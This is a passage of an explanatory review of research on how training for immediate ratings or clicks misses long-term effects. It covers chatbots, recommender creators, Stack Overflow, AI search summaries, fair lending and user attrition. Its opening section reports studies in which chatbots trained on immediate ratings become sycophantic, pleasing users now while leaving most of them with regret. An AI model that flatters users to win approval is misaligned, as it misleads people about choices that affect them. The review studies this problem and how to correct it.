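The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

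| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, even though one served people far better. The improvement also carried over slightly to a general test of sycophancy, where the hindsight version scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings (lower is better).

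The method depends on the simulator, but the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulation, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for making a product sound better than it is. When they replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training, the average real outcome fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

That result comes from a task with a simple consequence, since a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Nobody has a comparable list of facts about whether a friendship will survive an argument. If simulated friends forgive too easily, ratings based on the simulation would leave out the damage that harsh messages do, and an assistant could learn to recommend such messages without deceiving anyone.

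Hindsight also has a horizon. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees $N$ steps beyond the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, seeing 100 steps ahead still allows an error of 36, when the largest possible total is 100. Seeing 500 steps ahead reduces the limit to about 0.65. The bound covers only the error from stopping early, and assumes that the rater sees the earlier steps correctly.

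Another limit of the experiments is that the raters used in training were simulated, although 200 real people tested the chatbots. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough for decisions with many stages.

### When everyone gets similar answers

Even a perfect account of what happens to one user would leave out some population-level effects. Suppose thousands of people ask an assistant for a story idea and all receive the same good one. Each may be satisfied, now and later, while their stories become more alike.

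Training on ratings can produce this result from a weak preference. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the assistant drifts away from the model they started with. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's chance of giving answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives that answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model suggests a story about a lighthouse half the time and one about a train the other half. If 55% of raters prefer the lighthouse, it will score about 0.2 points higher. The trained assistant then suggests the lighthouse 60% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$.

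With the weaker penalty, the share of users who receive the idea they prefer rises from 50% to 55%, while the chance that two users receive the same idea rises from 50% to 96%. The reward includes the gain in satisfaction but not the loss of variety, because each rating concerns only one user's answer.

Experiments suggest that AI can make people's work more alike. Denton and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which found that generative AI increased individual creativity but reduced the variety of the work as a whole. They also cite a 2025 study in which ChatGPT reduced the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. These findings don't establish that training on ratings caused this loss of variety. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, which could make their answers similar even before training on ratings.

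### "Alignment myopia" and the problem of paternalism

Denton and colleagues at Google use the term "alignment myopia" for the failure of immediate ratings to capture effects on thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and people's sense of identity and control. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first, while the specialists gradually lost expertise they needed to check its work. They also mention speculation that people who learn less may add less to the shared knowledge that models learn from.

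They do not recommend simply replacing ratings with a longer-term measure of engagement. Recommendation companies did something like this when they moved from clicks to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users stayed, even though people can keep using a service that harms them.

A better measure would be harder to train on. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them once not to overthink it may be reasonable, but repeating that advice for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and no single answer is clearly to blame. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difficulty of tracing a late result to earlier actions the credit-assignment problem.

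Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to account for long-run effects, each more demanding than the last. Developers could score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's view. They could train a model to predict from the early part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use the prediction as a reward. Or they could compare whole conversations by how much clarity or regret users reported later. The less demanding methods rely on proxies, which someone would have to check against later outcomes.

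All of these methods require someone to decide what counts as a good outcome. Both papers take seriously the objection that this is paternalistic. A user who wants reassurance may not want a company to decide that being challenged would be better for them. People and cultures also disagree about what a good life is, and a company could use "well-being" to justify steering users towards its own values.

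Anderson and colleagues reply that developers should offer long-term well-being as an optional objective. Users could ask the assistant to carry out a task, think it through with them or act as a coach who challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change the setting. Immediate preference would remain a reasonable objective for work such as coding and summarising. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults, labels and menu design also influence people.

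This answers the charge of coercion well, but it may limit how many people benefit. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, most people preferred the flattering version even after trying the alternatives. They chose between unlabelled chatbots after a few turns, so they might have chosen differently if someone had offered them a coach and explained its purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues still expect that offering a choice of styles won't be enough and that developers will have to change the models themselves.

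Training on immediate approval already favours some kinds of advice over others, so developers would not be neutral if they kept the present objective. Asking users a few weeks later whether they regretted a decision would leave more of the judgement to them, but it would raise privacy problems and many people might not reply. It would also leave out the other person in a quarrel. Anderson and colleagues propose handling harm to others through separate constraints on the assistant, which would apply whether or not the user was satisfied.

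## Recommendation and AI answers: effects on the people who supply content

Recommendation systems usually predict which item each user will like best and show it. Even if every prediction is right, a video platform can run short of good videos, because creators who get too few viewers post less or leave. An objective that covers only the user's enjoyment leaves out this effect on creators.

Chat assistants and search engines that answer questions directly can have a similar effect on the websites they draw on. Someone who already has the answer has less reason to visit the source or to contribute to it.

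### When the best match drives a supplier away

Suppose a platform has ten viewers and two channels, one about cooking and one about woodwork. A channel closes if fewer than four people watch it in a round. Six viewers get 10 units of enjoyment from cooking and none from woodwork. Three get 10 from woodwork and 2 from cooking. The tenth viewer gets 6 from cooking and 5 from woodwork.

A system that always picks the best match sends the tenth viewer to cooking, which leaves woodwork with only three viewers, so it closes after the first round. Both channels stay open if the system takes the minimum audience into account and sends that viewer to woodwork instead.

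| Round | Best match: welfare this round | Best match: total so far | Minimum audience: welfare this round | Minimum audience: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 72 | 168 | 95 | 190 |
| 3 | 72 | 240 | 95 | 285 |
| 4 | 72 | 312 | 95 | 380 |
| 5 | 72 | 384 | 95 | 475 |

Picking the best match is 1 unit ahead of keeping woodwork open after one round, but 91 units behind after five. If woodwork stays open, the tenth viewer loses 1 unit a round, while each of the three woodwork fans avoids losing 8.

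*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with six users and three providers, each of which needs two users to stay. Matching each user with their favorite provider produces slightly more than 10 units of welfare in the first period, but one provider then leaves, and welfare drops to slightly more than 8 in each period after that. If the system instead moves two users to providers they like almost as much, welfare stays just under 10 indefinitely.

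### Matching with a minimum audience

Mladenov and colleagues turn this into a constrained matching problem. In its simplest form, $n_q$ is the expected number of requests of type $q$, and $r(q,c)$ is the value to a user of getting provider $c$ for such a request. The system chooses $\pi_{q,c}$, the share of these requests that it sends to provider $c$. It also sets $y_c$ to 1 for each provider it will keep and to 0 for each one it will let go. If $\nu_c$ is the smallest audience that keeps provider $c$ on the platform, the problem is

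$$\max_{\pi,\,y} \sum_{q,c} n_q\,\pi_{q,c}\,r(q,c)$$

subject to

$$\sum_c \pi_{q,c} = 1, \qquad \pi_{q,c} \le y_c, \qquad \sum_q n_q\,\pi_{q,c} \ge \nu_c\,y_c$$

These constraints require the system to send every request to a provider it keeps, and to give each of those providers a large enough audience. The system still maximises only users' welfare, so providers matter only because users will want them later.

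Once the providers to keep are chosen, this is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. Choosing the providers is much harder, and no known method does it exactly and quickly in every case. But each extra provider tends to add less welfare when the platform already has many. Mladenov and colleagues use this property to prove that a fast method can always reach at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. In their experiments, they used a faster method without that guarantee. They let each $y_c$ be a fraction, solved the easier problem, and rounded the results to 0 or 1.

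In simulations where users' interests clustered around a few popular topics, the shortcut produced average welfare of −3.40 (the maximum is 0), compared with −5.68 for a system that always picked the best match. An average of 42 providers survived, compared with 34.4 under the best-match system. The gains were smaller when interests were spread evenly. Simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follower lists also ended with more providers and higher average welfare, although some of the best-served users were worse off.

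In these simulations, the system is given everyone's tastes and every provider's threshold, providers never change what they make, and no new providers arrive. Leaving out new providers probably exaggerates the damage from picking the best match. If a new woodwork channel opened soon after the old one closed, the three fans would lose much less.

A platform could instead guarantee every creator some exposure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) shows the drawback with an example in which creators are likely to stay only if they get about a tenth of all exposure. Recommending the best match gives one creator 95%, another 5% and a third nothing. A guaranteed minimum keeps the second creator, but it also shows people the third creator's content, which is of low value to every user. Constrained matching avoids this by letting some creators leave. However, it lets the platform decide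 whose work continues, and a wrong estimate of a creator's value could be hard to correct once that creator has left.

### Creators who stay but produce less

*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) models creators who decide how often to post. In this model, more precise matching pleases users in the short run but reduces the total amount of content.

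A small case of their model, with two creators and two viewers who each prefer a different creator, shows why. The platform divides each viewer's attention in proportion to how much the creators post, but counts each post by the preferred creator as $b$ posts. If every post costs the same to make, each creator does best by posting an amount proportional to $b/(1+b)^2$.

With $b = 1$, the platform ignores preferences, and viewers see their preferred creator half the time. With $b = 9$, they see that creator 90% of the time, but each creator produces 64% less than with $b = 1$. Precise matching gives each creator a nearly captive audience, so an extra post gains little attention.

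This result depends on creators posting mainly to compete for attention. Yao and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, report that creators on Instagram post more often when the platform sends them more traffic, but a non-disclosure agreement keeps the details private.

### Adding creators' satisfaction to the objective

An earlier project put creators into the objective itself. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a recommender on the reward

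$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{user's utility} + \lambda \times \text{creator's uplift}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The uplift is the creator's predicted future satisfaction if the system recommends their item, minus the prediction if it recommends someone else's. This saves the system from working out how each recommendation affects every creator on the platform. The simplification is exact only if creators who miss out don't care who was chosen instead.

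The method works best when extra attention matters less to creators who already have plenty. If satisfaction is the natural logarithm of total views, 10 more views add 0.69 for a creator who has 10 and only 0.01 for a creator who has 1,000. The system therefore tends to promote small creators, who might otherwise leave. In simulations with 50 users and 10 creators, values of $\lambda$ up to about 0.6 made creators more satisfied with little harm to users, and some of these values made users better off too. Values close to 1 clearly hurt users.

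Zhan and colleagues also found a case where the method backfired. They modelled creators' satisfaction as rising steadily with attention, but faster for one group than for the other. The system favoured the more responsive group, which raised total satisfaction but reduced the number of creators who stayed. The new objective included creators' total satisfaction but not how many of them remained. They suggest rewarding the system for increasing a creator's chance of staying, which would address this case more directly.

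Evidence from real creators partly supports the assumption that early attention matters most. Srinivasan (2023) found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month, and that they valued the first units of attention most.

### Live experiments with creators

An ordinary A/B test can miss changes in what creators supply because it divides the viewers but not the creators. If the platform in the first example tried the minimum-audience policy on half its viewers, both halves would choose between the same two channels. If the woodwork channel closed, both halves would lose it, so comparing them would not show the loss.

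Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, avoided this problem on Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users, by dividing both viewers and creators into groups and showing viewers only videos by creators in their own group. For each new video, the treatment system looked for 200 people who were likely to react to it. It gave more weight to likes and comments than to viewing time, because creators can see those reactions but not how long people watched.

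These recommendations took up only 2% of all exposures. Over 21 days, the number of creators posting each day gradually rose to 2.9% above the level under the baseline system, which already gave some priority to little-seen videos. The number of daily users and their viewing time did not fall. This is good evidence that a small share of exposures can increase supply with little immediate loss of viewer activity. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the additional creators keep posting or whether viewers benefit later.

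Tests that divide both viewers and creators into separate groups leave each viewer with fewer videos to choose from. According to the model in *The Price of Isolation* (2026), the average creator in such a test loses the same proportion of engagement as the average viewer. These losses give companies a reason to keep the tests small or short, even though the supply of videos can take a long time to respond to the change being tested.

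*ALM-MTA* (2026) reports a live test of a method that estimates how much recommendations lead people to make their own videos. When the platform used these estimates in its ranking, the number of people who posted in a given week rose by 0.57%, while viewing time per user rose by only 0.02%. A company that judged the change by viewing time alone would have seen almost no reason to adopt it.

The interests of viewers and creators sometimes conflict. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed two experiments from 2022 on an Asian video platform where about 99% of creators had fewer than 1,000 followers. In the viewer experiment, the platform removed half of these small creators' videos from its recommendation pool, and people watched for 0.33% longer. In the creator experiment, the platform gave some small creators more exposure, and they made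 5.87% more videos of about the same quality.

The viewer result alone would have been a reason to hide small creators, although the most active viewers, who account for most of the viewing, watched less when the platform did so. The effect on creators was small relative to the added exposure, since it took 266% more exposure to get 5.87% more videos. The response was stronger among the more popular of the small creators, which fits poorly with the idea that extra attention always has the largest effect on creators who get the least.

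Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report a similar conflict in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*. In a week-long experiment in January 2021, a video platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to one group of users. These users watched for 1.34% less time but uploaded 2.71% more videos, even though they had not become more popular themselves. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing many popular creators in a feed discourages people from posting because the competition looks too strong.

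The number of people who respond to attention may be small. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026, *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*) studied an older experiment on 4.9 million users, in which Twitter showed some people's posts more prominently for two weeks. On average, each additional like, reply or repost led the recipient to spend about 8 more seconds on the site over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was over two minutes.

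Mummalaneni and colleagues also point out that Twitter could not have given everyone the same benefit, because raising every post's score equally would not have changed the order of the posts. The same limit applies to other experiments that boost selected creators. Some of the extra attention those creators receive would otherwise have gone to creators outside the treatment group, so the platform as a whole may gain less than the promoted creators do.

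### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

People who ask a chat assistant for help may never visit the website where others have discussed the same question. They also don't post a public question for anyone to answer. Their conversation may solve the problem faster, but the next person with that problem can't look up that conversation.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs measured this effect on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023; later version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024). Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But posts had already fallen from about 110,000 a week in 2016, so the researchers had to estimate how many there would have been without ChatGPT.

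The study compared Stack Overflow with four sites where ChatGPT was less likely to replace human answers. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was still poor at. The other two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers. ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China, although some people there reached it by other means.

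The method, called difference-in-differences, treats the change on the comparison sites as a guide to what would have happened anyway. If posts fell by 25% on Stack Overflow and by 10% elsewhere, for instance, the estimated effect would be

$$1 - \frac{0.75}{0.90} \approx 17\%$$

The researchers also allowed each site its own long-run trend, and estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by about 16% on average and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The effect on questions alone was smaller, at roughly 11% to 12% depending on how one converts the estimate, and statistically weaker.

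The decline was larger for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT had probably learned more about. Votes per post did not change, which suggests that the missing posts were not only trivial or repetitive. Votes are an imperfect check, though, because some voters may have turned to ChatGPT too.

Simpler comparisons give larger estimates. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that questions with accepted answers fell by 26% after ChatGPT's release. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any decline that would have happened without ChatGPT.

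Even the comparison with other sites doesn't completely isolate ChatGPT's effect. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers on 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, 2026), and the ban may have removed or deterred some posts. But some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT, which would make the estimated effect too small.

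### Search summaries and visits to publishers

Google now puts an AI-written summary above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 58% of them made at least one search that produced a summary.

In a sample of nearly 69,000 searches, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time.

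If the summaries caused the whole difference, they would cut clicks on ordinary results by nearly half. Pew's data can't establish that, because Google decides which searches get a summary. People with a simple factual question might have clicked less often even without a summary. An experiment that hid the summaries from a random group of users would show how much of the difference they cause.

Publishers have blamed AI summaries for falling traffic. A publisher that earns money from advertising or subscriptions loses a chance at revenue with each lost visit, even if the summary is accurate and the reader is satisfied. A fall in clicks shows that the incentive to publish has weakened, but not that less is being published, since some publishers can cut costs or find other readers.

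### The knowledge collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what could happen if people across a society learn less because AI advises them well. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's circumstances. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with investing. People need to know how shares differ from government bonds, and also how much risk they can tolerate and when they will need the money.

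Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people who study their own options also add a little to what everyone knows, perhaps by asking a question in public or correcting an error. People have little reason to consider this contribution when they decide how much to learn. If AI gives them good personal advice, they put in less effort, and the community's knowledge stops growing or shrinks.

An example with invented numbers shows how decisions can improve at first and get worse later. Suppose general knowledge starts at 100. Each year a fifth of it becomes outdated, and people's learning adds 20 units. The quality of decisions is general knowledge multiplied by how well people understand their own situation, which starts at 0.6, so quality is steady at 60. An AI adviser then raises that understanding to 0.9, but people learn less and add only 8 units a year. Quality first rises to 90, then falls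 toward 36 as general knowledge declines toward 40.

| Year with the AI adviser | General knowledge | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 88 | 79 |
| 3 | 78 | 71 |
| 4 | 71 | 64 |
| 5 | 65 | 58 |
| Eventually | 40 | 36 |

A test in the first year would show that the adviser improved decisions by half. By the fifth year, people decide slightly worse than they did without it. No single user can prevent this by refusing the advice, because one person's learning barely changes the total.

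The example keeps people's effort constant after the adviser arrives, so general knowledge settles at 40. In the full model, it can fall further. Knowing your own situation is less useful when general knowledge is poor, so people may respond to its decline by learning even less. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can eventually vanish if people readily cut back their effort and the AI's recommendations are accurate enough.

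In the model, welfare is therefore highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, while better ways of sharing and combining what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely. The Stone Center summary concludes that policy would generally need a temporary moratorium on such AI while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

A cap is a drastic recommendation to base on a theoretical model. The model shows that collapse can happen under certain conditions, but it doesn't estimate whether any real society is close to them. A cap would also immediately deprive people of better advice in areas where accuracy may matter a great deal. Improving how people share knowledge looks like a safer first step, since it helps in the model whether or not collapse is near.

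Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as a set of identical people who all choose the same effort. It has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know to younger ones. Robbins argues that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results about stability. People also differ, and a minority who enjoy learning or teach for a living might maintain general knowledge after most others had stopped contributing. The mechanism would also be weaker if AI systems added new public knowledge.

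*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI that learns from a population and influences what that population believes. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in every setting considered. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning about at least one subject.

### Payments and content made with AI

Companies that depend on suppliers have a commercial reason to keep them. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, show that even a platform interested only in advertising revenue would sometimes encourage creators by recommending content that isn't worth a viewer's time. Under a mild condition, the platform in their model also pays the most able creators, because giving them still more exposure would be an inefficient reward. Less able creators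 get only exposure, and the least able get neither, so whole niche categories can disappear.

AI developers can likewise pay publishers for licenses to use their work. The fees could replace some of the income publishers lose when readers stop visiting their sites, but the effect on supply depends on the terms. A fee for an existing archive gives a newspaper little reason to report next year's news unless the amount depends on new articles. If developers act like the platforms in the model, most of the money will go to the best-known publishers.

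Licensing is less suited to sites that rely on volunteers. A payment to the company that runs a forum may not reach the people who answer questions there, and many of them may care more about readers and recognition than about money. They lose readers and recognition when people ask their questions in a private chat with an AI instead.

AI can also help people produce content or find an audience for it. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) describes an experiment in which a video platform offered some creators AI-written titles. People watched more of these creators' videos, probably because the titles helped the platform recommend the videos to the right viewers. Creators with the tool made 5.246 videos on average, compared with 5.240 for those without it, so the platform got more viewing from almost the same number of videos.

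AI that writes whole articles or answers could make up for some of the lost human contributions, depending on what people need from them. An AI-written explanation of a common programming error may serve readers just as well, although AI output tends to be less varied. A first report of a new bug has to come from a person or system that has encountered it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI-written text was also a poor substitute for human writing when training new models, citing a comparison with photocopying a photocopy. A platform that tracks only the number of new items could therefore miss a decline in original contributions, because AI content can keep the total rising while the people who supplied first-hand knowledge leave.

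## Lending and user retention: decisions that change the population

A loan can change a borrower's finances for years. If the borrower repays, their credit score rises and the next loan is easier to get, but if they default, their score falls. A lending rule that looks fair to today's applicants can therefore leave some of them worse off when they next apply. An online service's population changes when badly served users leave, much as creators leave a platform that sends them too few viewers.

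### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. The bank approves everyone above a cut-off score, which can differ between the groups. In their analysis of real credit scores, the researchers assume that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default takes away 150. For a borrower who repays with probability $p$, the expected change is

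$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying. So it turns away people with a 70% chance, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. But it never willingly lends to anyone whose score is likely to fall, and Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that only maximises profit cannot lower a group's average score as long as its break-even point is stricter than the borrowers'.

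### The outcome curve

The outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the bank approves a larger share of the group. The average includes people the bank refuses, whose scores stay the same in the model. Because the bank approves applicants with the highest scores first, the curve rises and then falls as loans go to people who are less likely to repay.

The group's average score improves where the curve is above zero, declines where it is below zero, and stagnates where it is exactly zero. Liu and colleagues call decline "active harm". They call a result "relative harm" if it is worse for the group than the result under a bank that only maximised profit, even if the average score still rises.

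Suppose a fifth of the disadvantaged group repay with probability 90%, a fifth with 70%, a fifth with 50%, and the remaining two fifths with 30%. If the bank approves the top 20%, the average change is

$$0.2 \times 52.5 = +10.5$$

If it approves the top 80%, the average change is

$$0.2 \times (52.5 + 7.5 - 37.5 - 82.5) = -12$$

| Share of the group approved | Average change in score | Result for the group |
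|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | Improvement |
| 40% | +12 | The most improvement possible |
| 60% | +4.5 | Improvement, but less than at 20% |
| About 65% | 0 | Stagnation |
| 80% | −12 | Decline |
| 100% | −28.5 | Decline |

### Three lending rules compared

To see which approval rate a bank would choose, suppose the other group makes up 82% of applicants. Four fifths of its members have a 95% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 60% chance. A default still costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns.

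A bank that only maximises profit approves 20% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the majority. The disadvantaged group's average score rises by 10.5 points.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. The bank could comply by approving fewer people in the majority, but it would give up more profit on good loans there than it would save by avoiding bad loans in the smaller, disadvantaged group. So it approves 80% of each group, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls by 12 points.

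Equal opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of creditworthy people, those who would repay, in each group. In this example, the bank makes the most profit under this rule by approving 60% of the disadvantaged group and 72% of the majority, which includes about 78% of those who would repay in each group. More members of the disadvantaged group get loans than under profit maximisation, but the group's average score rises less, by 4.5 points.

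How the three rules rank depends on the numbers. If a default costs the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of about 91%. A profit-maximising bank then refuses everyone in the disadvantaged group, and the group's scores don't change. Under equal approval rates, the bank approves 20% of each group, down from 80% for the majority, and the disadvantaged group's scores rise by 10.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues show that either fairness rule can raise the disadvantaged group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them. Equal opportunity can make a bank approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would if it were only maximising profit.

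The researchers applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects on the group, and neither lowered its average. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules caused a decline. The scores and repayment records are real, but the researchers assumed that a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, and no bank tried the rules.

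Fairness rules look better if the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay. Such a bank will lend the group too little, so a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to result in too much lending.

Liu and colleagues also suggest adding the omitted effect to the objective. The bank would maximise the disadvantaged group's expected gain in score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of the group if the limit allowed. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, each extra loan would cost the bank, on average, half of what a repaid loan earns.

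This needs a reliable estimate of what loans do to borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that deals with some of the uncertainty. Users set the largest acceptable chance of getting a model with an unfair long-term impact, and the method keeps the risk below that limit. It still relies on data about what happened to people after earlier decisions.

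### Repeating the decision many times

Liu's model covers a single round of loans. D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated what happens when the same people keep applying and each repayment or default changes their credit scores. In the results described in *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), the bank that followed equal opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group over 100 steps, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under profit maximisation. But the group also received many more loans in total. Whether the rule helped depends on whether one measures welfare by credit scores or access to loans.

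The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it overall. Suppose that in the first year the bank approves 40% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year it approves 80%. If group A has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank approves 280 of the 400, or 70%. If group B has 300 in the first year and 100 in the second, the bank approves 200 of the 400, or 50%, a gap that an audit of each year separately would miss.

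Changes in the population can also make a fairer rule cheaper for the lender than it first appears. Lenders usually weigh profit against fairness using past data, where more of one means less of the other. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this trade-off can disappear once people's scores have responded to lending decisions. If members of a disadvantaged group tend to become better customers when they are given borderline loans than when they are refused, a fairer policy may also benefit the lender. In simulations based on the same kind of credit-score data, policies that gave fairness only a little weight were worse for both the lender and fairness than a policy that gave it more.

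This result applies when the lender counts only the costs of loans it makes. If it instead tries to minimize wrong decisions, its results can improve because borrowers have become less likely to repay. For example, refusing everyone in a group is wrong half the time if half of them would repay, but only a tenth of the time if a tenth would. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that a gain for the lender doesn't mean borrowers are better off.

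### How a service loses its minority users

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services such as speech recognition, where companies retrain the model on data from current users. A model that minimises average error gives most weight to the largest group. If smaller groups get worse service, more of their members leave, the next round of training includes less of their data, and the new model serves them even worse.

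In their model, the number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average error, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of users who stay at that level of error, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a voice assistant gains no new users and has one setting $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Its error rate is $(1-\theta)^2$ for people with the majority accent and $\theta^2$ for people with the minority accent. The average error is lowest when $\theta$ equals the majority's share of users. The company retrains the assistant every round, and each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate.

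| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 16% | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 504 | 256 | 11% | 44% | 22% |
| 3 | 447 | 143 | 6% | 57% | 18% |
| 4 | 420 | 61 | 2% | 76% | 11% |
| 5 | 414 | 15 | 0.1% | 93% | 3% |

The company's metric improves every round, but by the fifth round the assistant has lost 96% of its minority users. Each new model is already the best possible one for the users it was trained on, so a better training algorithm would not help.

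Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues began with two groups of the same size and a model that was about equally accurate for both. Small random differences eventually left one group with slightly fewer users, and retraining made the difference larger. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from that group remained.

### Averages over the people who remain

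The average error fell partly because it no longer included the people with the highest error. Average satisfaction scores rise for the same reason when unhappy users leave. If 60 users score a service at 8 and 40 score it at 3, the average goes from 6 to 8 when the 40 leave, although nobody is better off.

A company can avoid this by tracking everyone who was a user at the start. Suppose the 40 people switch to another service and rate it 2. The mean for the original 100 users is then 5.6, so they are worse off overall than before. Tracking everyone takes more work than surveying current customers, because the company has to find people who have left.

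### Training for the worst case

If a company knew which group each user belonged to, it could train its model to minimise its error on the worst-served group, but many services don't collect this information. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that needs only a guess at the size of the smallest group it should protect.

The method, called distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average error under the worst of many possible reweightings of the training data. Protecting a smaller group requires allowing more extreme reweightings. If the group makes up at least a share $\alpha_{\min}$ of the data, its error is never higher than the worst-case error, so reducing the worst-case error lowers the upper limit on the group's error.

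In practice, developers can do this by changing the loss function. They choose a threshold $\eta$ and minimise the average of

$$\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. With $\eta = 0.5$, a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, a loss of 0.7 counts as 0.04, and a loss of 0.9 counts as 0.16. Training therefore ignores examples the model already handles well and concentrates on the worst ones, whoever they belong to.

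Protecting the worst-served group can leave a service with fewer users overall. In the voice assistant example, minimising the higher of the two error rates would set $\theta$ at 0.5 and give both groups an error rate of 25%. By the fifth round, the service would have 127 minority users instead of 15, but only 190 majority users instead of 414. A real service might find a model that serves both groups well, which a single setting cannot do.

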